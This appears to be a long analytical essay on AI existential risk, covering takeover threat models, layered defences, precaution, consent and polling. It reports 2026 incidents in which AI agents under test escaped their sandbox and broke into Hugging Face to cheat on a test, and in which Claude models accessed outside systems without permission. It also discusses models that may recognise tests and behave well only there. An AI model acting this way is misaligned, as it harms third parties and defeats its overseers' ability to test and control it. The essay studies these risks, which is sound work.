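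The choice of chess favours this argument, however, because greater intelligence doesn't guarantee a win in every game. In noughts and crosses, a child who knows the right replies can force a draw against even a superintelligence, because there is no winning line to find. The argument therefore depends on whether defending humanity is more like chess or noughts and crosses. RAND's finding on nuclear weapons suggests that some attacks would fail however clever the attacker is, since there are only so many warheads. Its worries about geoengineering suggest that others might succeed. Chess looks like the better comparison, because the world offers vastly more moves than either game and every new technology adds some, but that is a judgement about the world and doesn't follow from the attacker's intelligence alone.

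### Control first, extinction later

The Observatory's main objection to RAND is that its researchers used the wrong threshold. People who seize power seldom kill everyone they intend to rule. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. That was roughly one death per 8,000 inhabitants, whereas RAND looked for ways an AI could kill all but a few thousand people on Earth. The Observatory argues that an AI would need only to show enough strength, and disable enough of the opposition, for people to stop resisting. Persuasion would help, as would stolen money, which the AI could use to hire people. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

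If this is right, several of the obstacles that reassured RAND become smaller. Communities that isolate themselves during a pandemic are much less of a problem for a world government that can spend a century looking for them than for an attacker who has one chance. An AI would still have to keep its power stations running without human workers, but it would not need that ability on the day it took over.

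The Rotterdam figure is misleading, though. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had been fighting its way into their country for four days and was ready to occupy it. The bombing was decisive because it had that army behind it, so the death toll is a poor measure of how much power the Germans needed. The Dutch could also expect that most of them would survive an occupation. People who thought their conqueror meant to exterminate them would have less reason to surrender, although an AI might conceal that aim, or might not have it yet. The occupation also ended within five years because other countries defeated Germany. To make its position permanent, an AI would have to control every country at once, which no human conqueror has done.

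The AI would also depend on human workers for a long time. They could strike or sabotage the machines, so it would have to keep them obedient until it could replace them. Under the Observatory's argument, the AI could put off running without people, but it would still have to do so eventually. This argument is also harder to check than RAND's. One can count warheads and estimate how much farmland they would contaminate, but "any means" and "any timespan" are too open-ended to measure. The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it.

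Still, the objection is right that permanent control by an AI would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone then alive reached old age. Anyone who uses RAND's estimates of survivors to show that AI poses no existential danger therefore also has to show that AI could not take lasting control, or that people would eventually regain it.

### One cause behind several failures

An opponent that adapts also changes how to calculate the risk. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. To cause extinction with an engineered virus, for instance, terrorists would have to release it despite the police, spread it despite quarantines, and infect even submarine crews and isolated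 peoples.

The probability of extinction from a given danger is then

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe at all, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global if it happens, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction. The word "if" matters here. Each figure after the first assumes that the earlier layers have already failed, and the reason they failed may tell us something about whether the next one will hold.

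Take three safeguards that each fail one time in ten, for unrelated reasons. All three will fail together one time in 1,000, which sounds fairly safe. Now add a 5% chance that there is an agent able to defeat all three. In that case failure is certain, and in the remaining 95% of cases it is still one in 1,000:

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095

The chance that all three safeguards fail is now about 5.1%, some fifty times higher than before. By the formula, the first safeguard fails 14.5% of the time, the second fails 41% of the time when the first has failed, and the third fails 86% of the time when both others have failed. The rates rise because each failure makes it more likely that the agent is there. An engineer who tested every safeguard against ordinary faults would measure a 10% failure rate for each, multiply the three rates, and get an answer far too low.

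Making each safeguard ten times more reliable against ordinary faults would cut the chance of three unrelated failures from one in 1,000 to one in a million, but it would lower the total only from 5.1% to 5.0%. Halving the chance that the agent exists would cut the total almost in half. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend comparing options this way, by asking which probability people can halve the most times for the same money. They normally conclude that a large budget should be spread across all three layers, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. They make an exception where a layer is almost certain to fail. For example, preparing to contain a large asteroid strike after the impact would achieve little, so the money should go into deflecting asteroids and storing food.

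A superintelligence that could defeat any response would be a similar exception, and most of the effort should then go into prevention. That could mean abstaining or, if either can be done reliably, making the system's goals safe or denying it the access it would need. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that people may sometimes want to give up an accident-prone technology altogether in favour of safer ones, but they don't recommend abstaining from AI. They use a hostile AI as an example of "agency risk", in which someone or something deliberately tries to reach everyone and can anticipate plans for survival, and they describe this example as more speculative than their others.

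The obvious objection is that the 5% is itself in dispute, and the calculation can't be used to settle it. Putting in 5% gives a total of about 5%. A sceptic who puts in one in a million gets a total of 0.1001%, in which case ordinary safeguards are nearly all that matters.

With these safeguards, the agent accounts for half of the total risk once its probability reaches about one in 1,000. To conclude that improving the safeguards is the main task, a sceptic therefore has to think the agent is less likely than that. This threshold falls as the safeguards get better against everything else.

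The assumption that an agent is "able to defeat all three" safeguards is also strong. If it had an independent 50% chance of beating each, it would get past all three one time in eight, and the total would be about 0.7%, which is seven times the original figure rather than fifty. This is a good argument for safeguards that work in different ways, so that skill at breaking into computers doesn't help against a locked valve or a second person with a key. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to limit what each system can reach follows the same logic. A hostile state could also defeat several safeguards at once, by stealing passwords, bribing guards and bombing laboratories. But its people need somewhere to live afterwards, which gives it a reason to avoid an existential catastrophe.

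### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

The danger discussed so far comes from a single powerful agent. Kasirzadeh calls this view the decisive hypothesis. Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which makes suddenness part of the concept. Kasirzadeh argues that this description leaves out the accumulative route, in which smaller disruptions build up until society can't survive a shock.

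These smaller disruptions are the usual subjects of AI ethics, including disinformation, manipulation, cyberattacks, discrimination, mass surveillance and job losses. Researchers usually treat them separately from existential risk. Hinton, for example, has said that his concerns differ from those of Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of present-day AI, because hers are not "existentially serious". According to the accumulative hypothesis, these harms could together become existentially serious.

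A society with sound institutions might suffer one severe shock every decade, each with a 0.1% chance of destroying it for good. Its risk over a century would be about 1%. If distrust and weakened institutions raised the chance to 2% per shock, the risk over a century would be 18%, even if the shocks were no more violent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a real example of compounding, on a much smaller scale. The deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two aircraft on a runway, happened after a terrorist attack at another airport diverted flights there. The congestion forced planes to taxi on the runway used for take-off.

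The accumulative hypothesis is plausible but hard to test. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to decide when accumulated harms have reached a critical threshold, and without a threshold it is difficult to tell a society close to collapse from one with a lot of ordinary problems. Societies also recover, because newspapers, courts and voters react to harm, so the hypothesis holds only if damage builds up faster than they can repair it.

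*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that AI systems much like those of 2022 could raise the chance of existential catastrophes that people already worry about, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. This third account of the danger doesn't require superintelligence or a general weakening of society. The paper concentrates on how AI affects power and information.

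Their clearest example is rivalry between states. If American and Chinese leaders believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI will decide which country is stronger, they may cut corners on safety, cooperate less on other dangers, and invest in autonomous weapons. They also point to the power of technology companies over governments. In 2021, when Australia proposed making platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. A government that has trouble making a company pay for news might have even more trouble making it accept costly safety rules.

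Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits and do not estimate its net effect. This limits their argument, because the size of a risk factor depends on the net effect. If AI made war between great powers slightly more likely but made vaccines much faster to develop, it might lower existential risk overall. They make a good case that harmful pathways exist, but not that AI does more harm than good.

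The three descriptions support different policies. Abstention from superintelligence fits the decisive hypothesis best. If the danger comes from what the system can do, rules on its use may take effect too late to be enforced. But the hypothesis gives no reason to abstain from translation software or today's chatbots. Someone could also accept it and still think developers can make a superintelligence safe before they switch it on.

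The accumulative hypothesis, by contrast, mostly supports regulating uses. A ban on superintelligence would not stop people from using existing systems to spread disinformation and watch citizens. Abstaining from AI to stop these harms accumulating would mean giving up much of the AI that people already use, whereas rules on political advertising, surveillance and hiring would address the harms more directly. But when regulation covers one sector at a time, each regulator sees a tolerable harm in its own field and nobody adds them up. Abstention would also limit the harm if, as Boudreaux fears, people gradually lose control because increasingly capable systems take over their decisions. That harm grows with capability, so declining to build more capable systems would limit it.

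For AI as a risk factor, the answer depends on the mechanism. Governments can regulate surveillance as a use of AI, if they are willing to regulate themselves. But rules about use, such as what a hospital may do with AI, won't slow an arms race, because states are racing to develop the technology. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw on the idea of structural risk, which the governance researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe added to the more familiar categories of misuse and accident. A structural risk arises from how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, even if nobody misuses it and it works as intended. The incident view helps least with this kind of risk, because there may be no incident to prevent until a war starts. An agreement among all the competitors to hold back could help a good deal if they kept it.

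### The incidents of 2026

Until recently, arguments about AI agents choosing their own means relied on thought experiments and games. A real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into computer systems. It had reduced their usual safeguards for the test and put them in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for information that would let them cheat on the test. WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the agents went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

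OpenAI published a technical report in August and called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". According to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), the agents coordinated without human direction and downloaded four private collections of code between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. It said that the breach had not affected its own customers' data, and that the test conditions were unlike those in which it normally runs its models.

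Experts disagreed about what had happened, along much the same lines as the older argument. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told WVPE that the incident showed the most autonomy anyone had seen from a language model in a cyber operation. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and the AI had followed its instructions. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel, who thought that talk of AI "going rogue" shifted the blame from the company to the model. Matt Suiche, an engineer at a company that makes AI security agents, said in TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* that his firm's agents already achieved similar results without the latest models.

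Cools and Klingebiel are right about responsibility, since OpenAI told its models to attack and failed to contain them. But nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. The agents chose that target, which was outside the exercise, because it was useful for a goal within it. This is instrumental convergence on a tiny scale, and it doesn't require the machine to have ill will, or any will at all. Calling it obedience is not very reassuring, since the machine in the paperclip thought experiment also follows its instructions.

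The breach also gives some support to the incident view. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. Straight Arrow reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model for its defence because the safeguards on commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic prevented them from analysing the attack. This strongly illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that restrictions on AI can hinder defenders.

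Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems without permission during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. These cases are weaker evidence of dangerous goals than the Hugging Face breach, since an agent that believes a computer is simulated is not knowingly attacking anybody. How far the mistake excuses the models is disputed. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration was the best explanation and that the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, according to a critic's list in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled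 the matter better.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious. This is useful evidence that such behaviour is rare, but four in 481 million does not measure how likely a model is to misbehave when it has the opportunity, because in most of those records it had none. The company's first, smaller search had missed one of the four cases.

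None of these incidents proves that AI is an existential danger. No one died, and the models were a long way from being able to take over a country. The incidents are also weak evidence for either view over the other, because both predict them. Someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software expects it to break things when people test it carelessly. Suppose a reader gives the technology view a 10% chance of being right, and thinks a breach like this one had a 90% chance of happening by now if that view is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong. After the breach, the reader should raise the 10% to about 14%, a small but real increase.

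### A record without catastrophe

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that advanced AI is safe. People who think advanced AI is dangerous and people who don't both expect no catastrophe from systems too weak to cause one. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause a catastrophe, and learns only that these weaker systems have behaved safely, should therefore still think the chance is 10%. If a machine runs 300 times without an accident, one can be about 95% confident that its accident rate is below 1%, but only if the next run is like the others. A more capable model is a different machine, so an earlier model's record doesn't establish its accident rate.

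Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because they trusted the safeguards or the training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it asked for no redactions.

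Anthropic is less confident in its precautions against the kind of failure that the technology view predicts. Its *Risk Report* (2026) considers it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, meaning bad goals that affect their behaviour everywhere and that nobody has found. The report judges that the company's precautions are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from milder or already known problems, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the unknown and pervasive kind. In that case a single agent would be behind every failure, so Anthropic's confidence depends heavily on such misalignment being absent. The report considers it unlikely partly because of experience with earlier models, but also warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

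Limited capability does make models safer, which is a good reason not to panic about the models of July 2026, but that safety disappears as models improve. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's researchers thought that help from AI was a large part of the reason, though they disagreed about some of the details. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

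Better evidence would come from systems that could do serious harm, had what looked like a real opportunity, and consistently declined it. Restraint in weaker models is still some evidence against the technology view, since it would count in favour of that view if they often took such opportunities. But these tests work only if the system does not know it is being tested. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and a model with bad goals that recognised a test would have a strong reason to behave well in it.

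## How much risk is acceptable, and who may accept it

METR and Anthropic both judged the catastrophic risk from the July 2026 models to be low. A low risk can still be too high if people get little in return for it, or if they never agreed to take it.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström says no, as almost anyone would. A passenger with 40 years left to live who takes a 1% chance of death loses nearly five months of life on average, far more than the five minutes saved.

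Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release its GPT-5 model. He sees three differences, and thinks each gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

The passengers know the odds, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but said more research was needed. This reminds Häggström of the physicists who thought a nuclear explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere but also called for more work. The risk from a new model may be much smaller than 1%. Häggström thinks developers should have to show this before they release a model, which seems reasonable when the risk falls on other people.

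The stakes are also much larger, since a crash would kill four people and a rogue AI might kill eight billion. The comparison is weakest on the benefits, which Häggström acknowledges are also larger. Refusing the jump is easy because five minutes are worth so little, but an AI that could cure most cancers might give the average person more than five extra months of life. A 1% risk could be worth taking for that, just as a patient may sensibly accept a 1% chance of dying in an operation that will probably save them. Bostrom has calculated that, on some assumptions, people alive today could gain from superintelligence even if the risk were as high as 97%.

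The driver also asks his passengers first, while Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives he may be risking. This difference matters even if the benefits are larger, just as a surgeon needs the patient's permission even for an operation that is clearly worth the risk.

### The Faust parameter

In February 2023, while working on AI safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?*. A person's Faust parameter is the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as what came before the Big Bang. Aaronson confessed that his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest extinction risk at which someone would still let AI development continue.

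Some readers mistook the 2% for a forecast. Aaronson replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that it was only the risk he would accept. But he also forecast a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, for instance from nuclear war or climate change, and he favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

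If AI is as likely to save humanity as to destroy it, it leaves humanity's odds of survival roughly unchanged. Aaronson's case for proceeding therefore involves trading survival for knowledge only for people who think AI is more likely to destroy humanity than to save it. Aaronson has since become more worried. In his post on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares and ought to update his views.

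A 2% risk is very high by the standards of ordinary safety regulation. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, reports that people who try to say when a risk of death is too small to matter mostly choose one in 100,000 or one in a million, and rarely anything above one in 10,000. Aaronson's figure is 200 times one in 10,000. The comparison is a little unfair, because those limits are for risks that regulators can ignore, whereas Aaronson would want something enormous in return for accepting a 2% chance of extinction.

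### Expected deaths

Häggström won't state his own Faust parameter, but he shows why even a tiny one is hard to defend. If an AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". At 2%, the expected number is 160 million.

A chemical that gave each person an independent one-in-a-million chance of death would kill about 8,000 people. An AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone has the same expected number of deaths, but that number is an average of two outcomes, the almost certain one in which nobody dies and the one in which everybody does, so the model could not actually kill 8,000 people.

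Hansson thinks averages are a good guide when the same kind of event happens often. If compulsory seat belts cut the expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year. But random effects don't even out over a single choice, and Hansson argues that they never could for the most extreme outcomes, such as nuclear war.

A large enough loss can also make even a tiny risk of it unacceptable. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should bet on God's existence, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Calculations of expected deaths can lead to similar conclusions. If they count the 10<sup>16</sup> people who might live on Earth in future, a one-in-a-million risk amounts to 10 billion expected deaths. Some of Bostrom's estimates also include people who might settle other galaxies, and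 on those even a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup> can mean trillions of expected deaths. Taken literally, such calculations would make crossing a street seem too dangerous. Häggström suspects that crossing one is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War.

Decision theorists haven't agreed on a solution. They could ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, but the cut-off would be arbitrary, and people could get under it by dividing a large risk into small ones. Häggström takes the figure of 8,000 seriously but won't declare a one-in-a-million risk forbidden on that basis alone.

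None of this helps someone who thinks the risk from AI is several per cent. That is an ordinary probability, much higher than the chance of the house fires people insure against every year. Häggström puts the present risk higher still, well into double digits. The dispute matters more to people who think the risk is tiny, and they need to be very sure of their reasoning. Hansson points out that unless they are, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be most of the risk. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument behind a one-in-a-million estimate is mistaken, and that the risk would then be 1%. The overall risk is about eleven in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

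### One release or all of them

A company that accepts a 2% risk for one model would presumably accept it for the next, and so would its competitors. If each release carries an independent risk *p*, the chance of surviving *n* releases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 2% per release, that falls to about 49% after 35 releases, which is why Häggström warns against using the Faust parameter for one model at a time. The total risk of catastrophe grows like this:

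| Risk per release | After 10 releases | After 35 releases | After 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Someone who would accept 2% for the whole undertaking, and expects 100 releases, could therefore accept only about one in 5,000 for each.

In *Time for caution*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) argues that serious risks typically build up in this way, over many choices, none of which is dangerous enough by itself to trigger precaution. The precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for action against serious possible harm before anyone has proved it, is therefore of little use unless it covers a series of choices. Even then, Thoma thinks, people will tend to put off acting. The threshold is vague, so nobody can identify which release crosses it, and one more release never seems to make the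 difference.

People also disregard risks they have already survived. Suppose a government decides to allow a total risk of 2% from AI, and twenty releases at 0.1% each use this up without an accident. The twenty-first would add only 0.1%, and the earlier risks are over, so stopping seems pointless. The same will be true of the twenty-second. The government could avoid this mistake by adding up the risk of all the future releases that the same reasoning would permit. If that reasoning permits the next release and the 79 after it, the government is deciding whether to accept a further risk of 7.7%.

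Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applies Thoma's argument to AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. She argues that if decision-makers consider a single system, the precautionary principle may even require them to build it, because one system adds very little risk and could do a lot for medicine or public services. If they consider all decisions to develop and use advanced AI together, the principle would probably support caution. The principle doesn't determine which approach they should take. She doubts that they will take the wider view, because politicians have been short-sighted about climate change.

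Softening the principle tends to make the problem worse. According to *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, most of its defenders accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods, so they have to overlook small differences in catastrophic risk or set a threshold. Either concession allows small risks that can add up to a large one.

Vredenburgh's argument covers accumulative risk as well as decisive risk. Banks reduced their cash reserves for decades before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so nothing prompted stricter rules until the whole system was fragile. Central banks now run stress tests to find such weaknesses early, and Vredenburgh thinks researchers need to develop something similar for AI.

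AI researchers' own statements show how much the scope of a risk estimate matters. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, called the risk from present models low in September 2026, but put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. These judgements are consistent, because a 10% risk spread evenly over 100 releases is only about 0.1% per release.

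This arithmetic assumes that releases are independent, but models share designs and training methods. If all the danger came from one flaw that either all models had or none did, and the chance of that flaw were 2%, the total risk would be 2% after one release or after 100. The actual risk is probably between these two extremes. If 35 releases amounted to five generations of models, each with an independent 2% risk, the total would be about 10%.

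Developers also learn, so the risk may fall with each release. If it started at 2% and halved every time, the total would stay just under 4% no matter how many releases followed. But models are also becoming more capable, which may push the risk up. If it started at only 0.1% and grew by a tenth with every release, the total would reach 24% after 35 releases. The trend can therefore matter more than the starting point, and a company that reports a low risk for its latest model hasn't told people how the risk will change with later ones.

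Benefits add up as well. If each of 100 releases is worth its own risk, the whole series is worth the total risk, so weighing risks against benefits gives the same answer for each release as for the series. A fixed risk limit for each release causes problems. Aaronson's 2% was the risk he would accept for answering all the great questions at once, and a company that accepts 2% for each release takes that risk again every time for a few more answers. The benefit of a new model is also only what it adds to the previous one, which people already have.

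People who hold the incident view tend to judge models one at a time. They can ask what a new model could do, who might misuse it and which safeguards would stop them, and the answers will often be reassuring because the model is only a little more capable than its predecessor. Companies' safety tests work similarly. Under OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, testers rated each model in four areas (cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy) and took the worst rating as the model's overall risk, without adding it to the risk from earlier or later models.

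People who hold the technology view care more about where the series of models is heading. Superintelligence might arrive as a release only slightly better than the one before, so a regulator who only compared each model with the last might never make a decision about superintelligence.

Scope and view don't match exactly. Someone who holds the incident view can add up the incidents, and may find that the total stays small because safeguards improve as fast as the models. Someone who holds the technology view can approve any number of releases below a certain capability level. Still, the two can agree about everything a new model can do and disagree about whether to release it.

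The scope can also be too wide. All of science taken together probably carries some existential risk, but hardly anyone would give up science. It seems sensible to judge together the actions that people plan together. A company that is already working on its next model when it releases the current one should judge the programme as a whole. But no company controls the whole series of models, because its competitors release models too. Only governments acting together could decide about all of them, and it isn't obvious whose permission they would need.

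### Consent

The seemingly fair rule that no one may endanger people without their permission would forbid a company to release a model that might kill everyone, but it would also forbid nearly everything else. Hansson points out that anyone in a town could veto a neighbour's car because it might hit them, and the neighbour could veto that person's coal fire because of the smoke. He calls the result "a society of stalemates". If only one person in a million objected to a project that affected the whole world, there would be 8,000 vetoes. People with illnesses that AI might help to cure could likewise veto a ban on AI.

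In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) thought consent was the most promising justification for centralized decisions that impose risks, but that nobody could obtain it from large numbers of people. He suggested considering what a reasonable person would agree to instead. Hansson doubts that this will settle much, because reasonable people follow different rules about risk. For example, Aaronson might accept a 2% chance of catastrophe in return for the answers to the great questions, but many reasonable people would refuse.

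Hansson's own proposal starts from each person's right not to be put at risk by others. Others may override this right only if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because the people cars endanger may also drive. The fairness condition rules out a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society.

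Under this proposal, superintelligence would have to benefit a farmer who has never used a computer and give her a fair share of the gains, because she would face the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in an AI company. Companies couldn't meet this condition just by showing that total benefits exceed total risks. Hansson calls the proposal preliminary, and it doesn't specify how large a risk people may impose on the farmer in exchange for her share.

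Aaronson questions why AI developers should need permission that earlier inventors never had. He notes that nobody authorised anyone to upend society with the printing press, the car or the internet, and that now people have seen what AI can do, one could equally ask what right anyone has to take it away. But none of those inventions had a realistic chance of killing everyone, and people who disliked the results could change the rules afterwards, as they did with traffic laws. That would be impossible after an existential catastrophe.

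Häggström also rejects a universal veto and argues for democratic consent. He wants elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue that voters understand, and in 2025 he saw no such elections. By October 2026, data centres had become prominent in major American political races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). That is some progress, but a candidate's position on data centres is weak evidence of whether voters accept a risk of extinction.

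Even the consent of a well-informed majority might not be enough to justify the risk. If two passengers in the taxi wanted to jump the bridge and one didn't, the driver ought to let that one out first. Nobody can opt out of the risk from superintelligence. An American election would also leave out about 96% of the people at risk.

Polls give some idea of what American voters would choose. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that 63% of voters in a September 2023 YouGov survey thought regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. Three years later, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% of those polled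 supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it.

Support is lower for some other restrictions. In a Politico poll from the same month, 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people want to stop AI completely, though many want to slow it down. These results need not conflict, because someone can want to keep today's chatbots, slow down the next models and never build a superintelligence.

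Answers about the danger also vary with the question. Politico found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. When ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked about a "high risk" of human extinction, 33% of adults saw one, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the poll the Los Angeles Times reported, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

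None of these questions reveals the public's Faust parameter, because none asked how much risk people would accept in return for a particular benefit. The answers also depend on how much people know about AI, and an opinion given to a pollster falls far short of informed consent. But the answers make it hard for any company to claim that the public has silently agreed to the risk.

The survey results don't show a clear demand for abstention either. Most Americans in the CBS News survey wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China, but also wanted development to slow down. Both are possible only if China slows down even more.

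## When precaution calls for giving up a technology

A limit on acceptable risk, such as Aaronson's 2%, helps only if someone can estimate the risk. Estimates of the risk from superintelligence range from about zero to more than 90%, and nobody has a method for settling which is right. The precautionary principle is supposed to help with decisions like this one, but only some of its many versions could justify giving up a technology.

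### Weak and strong precaution

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under the Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The idea that uncertainty does not excuse inaction is called weak precaution.

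In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at the Wingspread conference went further by calling for whoever proposes a risky activity to bear the burden of proof, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Strong precaution makes this a rule that nobody may proceed until they have shown the activity to be safe. The proof has to meet some agreed standard but need not be absolute, since nothing can be proven absolutely safe.

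Whether a technology should be given up can depend on who bears the burden of proof. METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's July 2026 models were probably low-risk, but did not think the company had ruled out misalignment. On those findings, Anthropic may continue if critics have to prove danger, but must stop if it has to rule danger out.

People have often demanded certainty before taking precautions, although the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers weak precaution trivial because he thinks no reasonable person would do so. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regulators disregarded early warnings about asbestos because nobody had yet proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time somebody did, it was often too late to prevent the harm.

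Still, weak precaution can't justify abstention by itself. It rebuts the argument that people should wait for proof of danger before abstaining, but it supports safety research or compulsory testing just as well as abstention. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue from the precautionary principle and the human right to life that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Even if they are right, the obligation is to regulate, which a state might do without banning anything.

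Strong precaution can support abstention. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence applies it to one technology, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Requiring such agreement for every technology would be intolerable, because nobody could have shown in advance that cars or the internet were safe. Defenders of strong precaution therefore have to explain when it applies.

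### When the worst case should decide

Philosophers often interpret strong precaution as maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein's *‘We simply do not know’* quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Under the first option, you either receive $100 or are shot. Under the second, you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours the second option, and most people would agree if they had no idea how likely the shooting was.

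As a general rule, though, maximin is far too timid. If one option is worth either 7 or 6 and another is worth either 15 or 5, maximin favours the first. It gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to cases that meet four conditions, of which he took three from John Rawls's theory of justice:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
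- People care little about what they could gain beyond what the safe option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

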